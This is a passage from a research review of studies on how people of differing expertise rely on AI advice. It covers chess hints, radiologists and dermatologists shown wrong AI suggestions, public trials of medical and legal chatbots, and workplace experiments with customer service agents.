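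These results are good evidence against the idea that AI help generally makes people worse at checking. But the tasks suited unskilled users, because comparing an address with a cited page takes very little legal knowledge. Evidence is less useful to someone who can't interpret it, like the woman in *May v Costaras* who had a list of real but mostly irrelevant cases.

### Hints in chess

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested two kinds of AI hint on about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals. At certain critical moments, the AI either showed the player the best move or only flagged the moment as important. In some games, players got no help.

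Both kinds of hint improved play. Seeing the best move helped more at that moment, but on the moves that followed, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide, apparently because they had stopped thinking the position through. Players told only that a moment was important thought harder and also played better afterwards.

For expert players, the flag provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. Less experienced players gained less from it and often needed more explicit help. A flag indicates when to think, but a novice may not find the move even after thinking for a long time.

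Chess programs are so accurate that players had almost no errors to catch, so the experiment doesn't test the third claim directly. With a less reliable AI, the flag would be safer than a suggested move. A flag at the wrong moment wastes a few minutes, but a bad move shown as the best one could lose the game, and a novice would be less likely than an expert to see what was wrong with it. The novice would then have to choose between the flag, which is safe but of limited use to her, and the suggested move, which is more useful but which she can't check.

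## Diagnostic studies: clinicians of different experience reading images with AI

The chess players differed widely in skill, but their AI made almost no errors. In studies of medical images, researchers can vary both the clinicians' experience and the AI's errors. Clinicians usually judge the same images with and without an AI's suggestions, some of which are deliberately wrong. Researchers then split the results by experience and measure how much accuracy each group gains when the AI is right and loses when it is wrong. If the third claim holds between people, the least experienced clinicians should lose the most accuracy when the AI is wrong.

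Several of these studies leave out the reading without AI, which makes their results harder to interpret than they first appear.

### Mammograms with false suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI system, but the researchers had prepared them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

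| Radiologists | Average time reading mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | almost 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. On mammograms with wrong suggestions, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, as the third claim predicts, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong.

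Low self-confidence may be part of the reason. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists rated the AI's accuracy at a median of nine out of ten and their own skill at two.

### How often the AI would have to be wrong

Whether the inexperienced group gained or lost overall depends on how often the AI is wrong and on how well the group would have done alone. Dratsch and colleagues didn't measure the second, so it has to be assumed. Let u be the group's unaided accuracy and e the share of suggestions that are wrong:

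Accuracy with the AI = 79.7(1 − e) + 19.8e = 79.7 − 59.9e

The group breaks even when this equals u, so the break-even error rate is (79.7 − u)/59.9. For the very experienced group, it is (82.3 − u)/36.8.

| Assumed accuracy without AI | Break-even error rate, inexperienced | Break-even error rate, very experienced |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 60% | 33% | 61% |
| 70% | 16% | 33% |
| 75% | 8% | 20% |

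An inexperienced radiologist who would get 60% right alone does worse with the AI than without it once the AI is wrong on more than about a third of mammograms. In the experiment's main set, the AI was wrong on 30%, which implies an accuracy with the AI of about 62% for the inexperienced group and 71% for the very experienced group. Suppose the two groups would have scored 55% and 80% alone. The AI would then have raised the inexperienced group's accuracy by about seven points and lowered the very experienced group's by about nine, even though wrong suggestions misled the inexperienced group far more often.

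The calculation assumes that radiologists would follow the AI just as readily whatever its error rate. That is doubtful at high error rates, since radiologists who keep seeing bad suggestions will probably start to ignore them. The calculation also counts every wrong rating equally, although missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another scan.

A third assumption in the table is that unaided accuracy is the same on mammograms the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If the AI errs mostly on mammograms that beginners would also have misread, its errors lower their accuracy less. For example, beginners who would get 65% right on both kinds of mammogram break even at an AI error rate of 25%. If they would still get 65% right where the AI is right, but only 45% where it is wrong, they break even at 37%.

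### Errors that a real system made

*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (AuntMinnie, 2026) reports a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, in which ten readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye-tracking cameras also recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when readers used the AI. This large drop in detection occurred on cases where the AI was weak but the readers, working alone, were fairly good.

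On healthy mammograms, by contrast, readers did better with the AI's help even on images where both they and the AI were weak. The AI marked something as suspicious on 14 of these mammograms. Readers cleared only 21% of the 14 on their own, but 39% with the AI. This may be because the marks came with suspicion scores. On one healthy mammogram, the highest score was 35%, and the number of readers with a false alarm fell from six in ten to two in ten after they saw the AI's marks and scores.

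*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared nine readers with different levels of experience as they looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. Some of the scans included false alarms from an AI.

Without the AI, the inexperienced readers and the very experienced readers each rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the AI's false alarms, the inexperienced readers gave that rating in only 7 of 30, while the very experienced readers stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers seem to have lacked the confidence to stick to their judgement, rather than the ability to make it. The numbers are small, but they suggest that missing an AI's error doesn't always reflect a lack of skill.

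### Skin cancer and chest X-rays

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger study, in which 302 people from 41 countries, mostly dermatologists and trainees, sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses. They answered first alone and then after seeing the probability an AI gave each diagnosis. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

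The least experienced clinicians gained the most from AI and changed their first diagnosis more often, in 26.0% of cases compared with 14.7% for experts. But the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in their gains.

Confidence, at least as measured by how quickly they answered, made more difference among the experts. Experts gained 13.4 points on images they were unsure about and had no detectable gain on the rest. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched 30% of the time if they were confident and 54% of the time if they weren't. This was sensible, since their confident answers were usually right. The least experienced clinicians tended to accept contradicting advice even when they were confident.

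Tschandl and colleagues then made the AI favour a random wrong diagnosis in cases it had diagnosed correctly. The median effect of AI support went from a gain of 9.5 points to a loss of 6.3, and clinicians in every experience group were susceptible.

In Gaube, Suresh and colleagues' *Do as AI say* (2021), 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine diagnosed eight chest X-rays. Each came with advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants were told it came from an AI. The label made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

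Radiologists were much better than the other doctors at recognising bad advice when they rated its quality. Yet their accuracy was 40% higher with good advice than with bad, compared with 38% for the other doctors, so their diagnoses were at least as sensitive to the advice. Noticing that advice is poor evidently does not guarantee a better answer, which was also true of the experts who checked ratings of teaching videos.

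Skill did help in another comparison, where about 28% of radiologists misdiagnosed both X-rays that came with bad advice, compared with 42% of the other doctors. Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who missed both "susceptible", but nobody read the X-rays without advice, so the label also covers doctors who would have missed both diagnoses anyway. There were probably more such doctors outside radiology.

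### When skilled readers have more to lose

Contrary to the expected pattern, an AI's errors can reduce accuracy more among skilled readers than among less skilled ones, because skilled readers have more accuracy to lose. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* describes an older study of computer-aided mammography, in which Povyakalo and colleagues reanalysed how 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without a computer's prompts. With the prompts, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the relatively easy cancers, most of which the computer detected. The six most skilled readers found 14.5 percentage points fewer of the difficult cancers.

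Only the skilled readers had much chance of finding the difficult cancers, so they had the most to lose by paying attention to the computer. This is strong evidence that the weakest users aren't always the ones who make errors on hard cases. However, it is based on six readers and 15 cancers, and the researchers divided the readers into stronger and weaker groups after seeing the data.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of whether less skilled doctors benefit differently from AI assistance. The researchers analysed 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 324 patients, with and without a real AI's predictions. For each of 15 possible findings, such as fluid in the lungs, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far this was from the true probability.

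The AI moved some radiologists up to 1.4 points closer to the truth and others up to 1.3 points further from it. Neither years of experience, specialising in chest imaging, previous use of AI nor unaided accuracy predicted who gained, and the AI's own errors mattered much more.

Yu and colleagues also show how easily a study can find a false link between low skill and gain from AI. A radiologist who has bad luck on some X-rays without the AI will look weak and will probably do better on the second reading, with or without help, so the AI seems to help weak radiologists most. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and gain on the same X-rays, each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about 0.36 points of gain, but when they used different X-rays for the two measurements, they could no longer distinguish the relationship from zero.

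This result counts against the further conclusion that weaker doctors are worse off with AI, but it doesn't refute the third claim. Yu and colleagues measured only the net effect of the AI's right and wrong predictions, so larger gains and larger losses among weak radiologists could have cancelled out. Half the radiologists in their sample also had more than six years of experience, and few were beginners like those in the mammogram study, who averaged five months.

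### Explanations for beginners and for doctors

An AI can give reasons for its answer, which might help people notice when it is wrong. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested this in experiments that appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. In the first, 623 members of the public decided, for each of 12 images, whether it showed a harmless mole or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was wrong about two of the images, and its prediction came with one of four kinds of support.

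The first three columns below show Xu and colleagues' results in percentage points. The last column shows the break-even calculation for those results, this time with a measured baseline.

| Support for the AI's prediction | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 37% |
| Heat map of important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 | 38% |
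| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 39% |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | 39% |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. One model made the diagnosis, and a separate language model (GPT-4V) then wrote reasons for it that sounded convincing even when the diagnosis was wrong. When the first model mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves.

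Xu and colleagues call such explanations a double-edged sword, and Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, concludes in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people with the least medical knowledge are the most likely to be misled. But the break-even rates are almost identical. If people responded the same way at other error rates, written explanations would give the best overall accuracy of the four as long as the AI was wrong less than about 38% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong 17% of the time, and people gained 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 with only the confidence score.

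Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, though, because the AI mainly reduced false alarms. Across all four kinds of support, accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles and, by implication, only about one point on melanomas.

People who were wrong whenever the AI was wrong, the "deferential" group, had also been less accurate before they saw its advice, at 65.8% compared with 72.5% for everyone else. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. But part of the gap comes from how the group was defined. Anyone who initially misjudged both of the images the AI got wrong would be counted as deferential even if they ignored its advice, and those two errors would lower their initial score. The gap is 0.8 of an image out of 12, so those two images alone could account for most of it.

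In the second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming skin diseases from images in their own words. Their accuracy rose from 11.5% to about 33% with the AI, and barely changed when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Xu and colleagues describe the doctors as resilient. But accuracy of 11.5% can't fall far, and it doesn't fall when a doctor replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

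A better comparison comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. After adjustment for other differences, the share who were right only when the AI was right was about seven percentage points higher among students than among doctors. This difference is modest, but it supports the third claim when comparing different people.

Written explanations helped the doctors least of the four kinds of support, though this may have been chance. They made the doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right. Among doctors with written explanations, seeing the AI's answer before forming their own raised the share of deferential doctors by 19 percentage points. Seeing the AI's answer first made no detectable difference to the final accuracy of doctors as a whole.

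Experienced specialists may benefit more from a detailed explanation. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone. A bare diagnosis and a list of five possible diagnoses produced smaller gains that could have been due to chance. The pattern was similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience.

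When GPT-4's first choice and its reasoning were both wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time with the list and about 30% of the time with either of the other formats. These percentages come from only a few cases, which differed between formats. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave a bare diagnosis (75%). On the cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, though Spitzer and colleagues note that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice could make the most difference.

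Six breast radiologists made fewer errors with heat maps in a study covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The researchers shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category. When the AI's rating came first, the two least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the false ratings, and the two most experienced followed 30.0%. With heat maps, the two least experienced followed 20.0%. But the heat-map round came last, after two rounds with the same images, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

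### Doctors who can choose whether to ask

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which doctors, unlike those in most of these studies, could choose whether to see the AI's advice. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI critically, worked through six written cases. About 70% consulted the advice, which came from ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

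Doctors with sound advice put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice included planted errors. If the errors didn't lower accuracy on the other three cases, accuracy on the flawed ones was about 62%. So the errors lowered accuracy considerably even among trained doctors who were free to ignore the advice, although they still usually reached the right diagnosis. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. It also doesn't show whether the doctors who asked ChatGPT were the weaker ones, as the first claim would require.

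### The same doctors on lighter and darker skin

Nearly all of these comparisons are between people. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) compared the same doctors on images they found easier and harder, which is closer to this report's question. More than 1,000 dermatologists and general practitioners took part. According to MIT Media Lab's *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease when looking at images*, dermatologists correctly identified about 38% of the images overall but only 34% of those showing darker skin. General practitioners were less accurate overall and showed a similar drop. AI help raised accuracy, but more on lighter skin, and it widened the accuracy gap between lighter and darker skin among general practitioners.

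The wider gap doesn't prove that the AI was worse on darker skin, though it looks like an overlap of weaknesses. The gap could also widen if doctors accepted fewer of the AI's correct suggestions on darker skin. Suppose a doctor is right on 20% of images of lighter skin and 16% of images of darker skin, and an AI is right on 80% of both. If she accepts 60% of its correct suggestions whenever she is wrong, and never gives up a right answer, her accuracy rises to 58.4% on lighter skin and 56.3% on darker skin, which narrows the gap from 4 points to about 2. If she accepts only 50% of its correct suggestions on darker skin, her accuracy there rises to 49.6%, and the gap widens to almost 9 points.

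So a gap can widen because the AI is less accurate on darker skin, or because doctors are less able to recognise when its suggestions there are correct. In the second case, doctors would be relying too little on the AI where they are weak, which is the opposite of what the first claim predicts.

The quality of the AI clearly affects the gap. Xu and colleagues report that, among the primary care doctors in Groh's study, the gap narrowed with a version of the AI that was right 84% of the time and widened with one that was right 47% of the time. Their own study used an AI trained to be about equally accurate on all skin tones, and the gap among members of the public fell from 3.2 points to 1.7. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to report, for each skin tone, how often the AI's suggestions are correct and how often doctors accept the correct ones.

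## Trials with the public: symptoms and legal questions put to chatbots

In the diagnostic studies, the AI usually analysed the same image the clinicians did. But someone who asks a chatbot about a pain or a dispute with a landlord has to describe the problem herself, and the answer depends on what she includes.

### Ten medical scenarios

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested how well people do this. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK each read one or two of ten invented scenarios and imagined having the symptoms. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based that choice on.

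Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that would fit each scenario. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the combined list.

Three groups each used a different chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, the last of which searches the web before answering. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

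| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one when talking with a participant | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of answers named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2% gave the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a lead of about 13 percentage points and a success rate of at most 48%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

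The participants who used GPT-4o don't seem to have noticed that it wasn't helping. They were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What people left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which can point to gallstones.

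Two people given the headache scenario, which described a bleed around the brain, sent GPT-4o nearly the same message. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed the replies. GPT-4o told the person who mentioned the sudden onset to go to an emergency room, because the cause could be meningitis or a brain haemorrhage. It told the other person that the cause might be a migraine or tension headache, and suggested resting in a dark, quiet room.

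A person without medical training has little reason to think that mentioning the headache's sudden onset matters more than mentioning the cinema. But the omission only partly excuses the model's answer, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is worrying however it starts, and a doctor would have asked how it started.

Some of the models' other errors had little to do with missing facts. In two conversations, the model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it based its reply on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Participants also narrowed the conversation by asking closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress.

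### Correct suggestions that people didn't pick

Incomplete messages explain only part of the loss. On average, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but people included one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So people left out the relevant condition in about half or more of the conversations where the model had mentioned one.

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Conditions picked at random from the models' suggestions would have been relevant almost as often. That fits the third claim, since participants with little medical knowledge could barely tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones. But the trial has no comparison with doctors, or with a subject the participants knew well, so it can't show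 whether more knowledge would have led to better choices.

One participant trusted a suggestion because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others were more careful. One withheld some information and later used it to test the model's suggestions. Another, whose scenario involved kidney stone pain, noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms and steered it to the right answer.

### The same AI in different hands

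The earlier model of reliance treated the AI's accuracy on a type of task as fixed, but in this trial it depended on who was asking. Suppose a chatbot is right 95% of the time when a message includes the deciding symptom and 30% of the time when it doesn't. Someone who includes the symptom in 90% of their messages gets a correct answer 88.5% of the time, while someone who includes it in 60% gets a correct answer 69% of the time. Knowing which facts matter is a large part of medical skill, so people who lack that skill get worse answers from the same chatbot. Their weaknesses and the AI's therefore overlap even if the AI's own knowledge has no gaps.

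*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap. Most tests give a model a case that someone has already organized in medical terms, whereas patients have to do that themselves. In several of the Oxford comparisons, a model scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which its users in the trial scored below 20%.

Testing with simulated patients didn't reveal the problem either. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results barely predicted which scenarios people would find hard.

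The comparison is an imperfect test of the mechanism because it sets messages typed by lay people against complete scenarios written by doctors, and a doctor typing in a hurry would probably leave things out too. A better test would vary the user's skill and keep the chatbot the same.

In *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o mini. Half of them first had access to very short video lessons on using it, such as how to start a conversation. Evaluators who didn't know who had taken the lessons scored each conversation for the person's awareness of their own health needs. The average score was 2.95 with the lessons and 2.34 without. People aged 40 or over gained twice as much as younger people.

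So a little skill at asking questions seems to make a consultation noticeably better. Li and colleagues didn't test whether that skill made the diagnosis more accurate, and they had no comparison group without the chatbot.

### Trust in inaccurate medical answers

People in the Oxford trial often failed to use good suggestions, but people may also accept bad ones. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer patients, and had GPT-3 answer them as well. Four doctors rated 56% of GPT-3's answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a mixture of answers without knowing who had written them.

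| Source of the answer | Called valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated the less accurate answers only slightly below the accurate ones, and no lower than the doctors' answers. The differences in willingness to follow the advice could be due to chance.

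An answer could be labeled "low accuracy" merely because most of the judges said "maybe" when asked whether it was accurate. The judges may also have been harsh. Three of the four later rated the website doctors' answers, knowing which answers came from an AI, and they rated the AI's as significantly less accurate. Other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. So some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been about as good as the doctors', in which case the public was right to rate them similarly.

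GPT-3 is also very old now, and the participants only imagined asking the questions. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reviews experiments in which people were less inclined to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's. Those results also rest mostly on what people say they would do.

Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, asked people what they had done with health information they found. Of the 63 who had used chatbots, 48% had followed the advice and 19% had checked it elsewhere. Both figures were lower than for search engines and health websites. The sample is small, but the results suggest that people aren't especially likely to follow chatbots' advice and seldom check it.

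### Legal advice from a lawyer or a language model

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran similar experiments with legal advice. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by posts on a Reddit forum, and collected an answer to each from a British lawyer and from ChatGPT running GPT-4o. Members of the public rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

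Fifty people who didn't know the source rated the model's advice 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 people found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 people, who knew the source, rated the two about equally. People weren't good at guessing the source. Given one text of each kind, they would have picked out the lawyer's about 59% of the time.

Preferring the model's advice is a mistake only if that advice is worse, and Schneiders and colleagues didn't assess its accuracy. But the model and the lawyers sometimes gave conflicting advice. One question came from someone whose council had refused permission for a metal fence. GPT-4o advised complying with the council. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height rules needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless special protections apply, such as those in a conservation area. A reader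 who doesn't know planning law has little to go on except how the answers sound.

In another question, a man's child gave the wrong name for the law under which he had been ticketed, calling it the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated the name and explained what this law prohibits, much as older models accepted other false premises. The lawyer worked out which Act the ticket probably referred to and answered on that basis. A good professional corrects the client's question before answering it, which the Oxford participants needed and often didn't get.

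### Chatbots that ask questions back

The models in the Oxford trial are two years old, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But more knowledge can't make models much better at identifying conditions, because the old ones already did so about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. Getting users to supply the missing facts could help much more.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this on people's own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app discussed their symptoms with a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers randomly assigned each user to an ordinary, user-led chat or to one of four versions in which the chatbot interviewed them first. They counted the chatbot as correct if its list of five possible diagnoses included the one the person reported getting from a healthcare provider.

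Accuracy was on average 27.6% higher with the interviews. It was 77.5% for the two versions that covered the topics doctors learn to ask about, such as when the pain began and what makes it worse. The other two versions left the choice of questions to the model and had an accuracy of 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model could evidently generate suitable questions, but it often didn't in an ordinary chat. According to Breda and colleagues, all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation.

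The chatbot's lists were also more accurate than lists by doctors who read the same conversations. This comparison somewhat favors the chatbot, because the doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

Only 1,228 participants had a usable diagnosis to compare with. To get this group, Breda and colleagues removed conversations that contained too little information for any diagnosis, which are the worst examples of the problem they were studying. Some participants had already seen a doctor and may have known what to mention. The trial also scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. Participants in the Oxford trial did little better than chance when choosing from about two suggestions, and choosing from five could be harder still. Having the chatbot ask questions helps with the facts people leave out, but it may not help them choose.

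People seem to like chatbots that ask them questions. In Sayres, Hao and colleagues' *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people put their own health questions to two chatbots and preferred the one that asked for context, rating it more helpful and better tailored to them. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered nearly 6,000 American adults either a minimally instructed chatbot or one of two that guided them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians found the guided conversations more comprehensive, and the people who had them more often felt ready for the visit. Feeling ready is weak evidence of being better informed, but these people were going to see a doctor anyway, who could catch the chatbot's mistakes.

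Newer systems can still misjudge urgency. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a test in which ChatGPT Health advised an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, if the message mentioned that friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. A frightened patient might well mention this and could get worse advice as a result.

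### Invented illnesses and real ones

One objection to the Oxford trial is that nobody in it was ill. Participants earned £2.25 for reading about someone else's headache. A person with a real headache can say exactly where it hurts, has a strong reason to keep asking questions, and may mention the sudden onset first because it was the most frightening part.

The scenarios were easier than real illness in one way, because the text included every relevant fact and participants only had to pass it on. The control group worked from the same scenarios for the same pay and still named more conditions. But the invented setting may have affected the two groups differently. Readers of a health website can compare the symptoms it lists with the scenario, whereas chatbot users have to decide what to type, which may be harder when the symptoms are someone else's.

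The Fitbit trial is the best evidence that the information gap is not just a product of invented scenarios, since its participants described their own symptoms and the chatbot still did worse when they led the conversation. We don't yet know whether real patients are also bad at choosing among suggestions. Bean and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic conditions once chatbots do well with scenarios, because testing them on sick people sooner would be risky.

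### Which comparison matters

In the Oxford trial, people using chatbots did at least 60 percentage points worse at naming a condition than the models did alone. The gap matters to developers because it shows how much accuracy could improve with better conversations. It doesn't show that anyone was harmed, because the models alone were given scenarios written by three doctors, which real patients don't have.

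Comparing chatbot users with people relying on their own judgement would show whether a chatbot beats guessing, but no group in the trial had to rely on judgement alone. The trial's web page says that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement, but the trial supports only the claim about searching, and only for naming conditions. The chatbots made no detectable difference to how well people chose the level of care, which probably matters more to a patient's safety.

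For someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot, the control group is the fairest comparison because its members used their usual sources, which is closest to what she would otherwise do. But AI summaries in search results were not yet common in autumn 2024, so a control group today would be partly using AI as well.

Some people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms would otherwise have gone to a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey in which 41% of those who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. None of the groups in the Oxford trial saw a doctor, so it can't show what people lose if a chatbot's answer keeps them at home.

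## Workplace experiments: who gains from AI assistance

Workplace experiments can follow people doing their own jobs for weeks and compare them with colleagues who have no AI. In most of these experiments, the weakest workers gained the most from AI. If people relied on AI most where both they and the AI are weak, those workers should have gained little or done worse.

### Customer support and legal work

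Shen and Tamkin (2026) note in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* that earlier studies of call centres, consulting, legal questions and writing consistently found that less experienced and less skilled workers tended to benefit most from AI. In the best-known of these studies, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed customer support agents while a software company gradually introduced an AI that suggested replies. Agents with the AI resolved 15% more issues on average. In the study's 2023 working paper, the gain was 34% for new and low-skilled agents and close to zero for the most skilled.

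The agents' messages suggest a reason. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review that covers the working paper, reports that the AI's recommendations led less skilled agents to write more like highly skilled ones. So the AI was good at the parts of the job that weak agents were bad at, which is the opposite of the second claim. The best agents already wrote that way and had little to gain.

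The evidence from legal work is weaker. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2023) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. GPT-4 saved weak and strong students about the same amount of time. It improved the quality of their work only slightly and only on some tasks, and on those the weakest students improved most. Strong students had less room to improve, so this doesn't show that weak students were better at using GPT-4. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a later trial in which two newer tools, OpenAI's o1-preview and a legal assistant that looks up sources, improved quality on most of the tasks. The small gains in the first trial may therefore be due more to the older model than to the nature of legal work.

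### Who used the AI at Alibaba

Few workplace experiments show whether weaker workers also rely on AI more. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this among 5,940 first-year customer service agents at the online retailer Alibaba. For four weeks in early 2024, about half had an AI assistant that suggested what a customer's problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it.

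Ni and colleagues sorted the agents into fifths by their customer ratings before the experiment. The weakest fifth used the AI's suggestions in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for the strongest fifth. This fits the first claim as it applies to differences between people. The table shows the effects of having the assistant, with ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Agents | Change in customer rating | Time to identify the problem | Length of the whole chat |
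|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest fifth | +0.81 | −6.4% | −5.7% |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | −10.4% | No clear change |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | −10.9% | −2.3% |
| Fourth fifth | No clear change | −7.1% | No clear change |
| Strongest fifth | −0.28 | −3.9% | No clear change |

The AI may not have caused all of the large gain among the weakest agents. Average ratings for those with the AI rose by 0.80, from 2.18 to 2.98, which nearly matches the estimated effect of 0.81. That implies that the weakest agents without the AI hardly improved. This would be surprising, because some of them must have had bad luck with their earlier ratings, like the seemingly weak radiologists in the study by Yu and colleagues. Good luck with earlier ratings could also explain some of the fall among the strongest agents.

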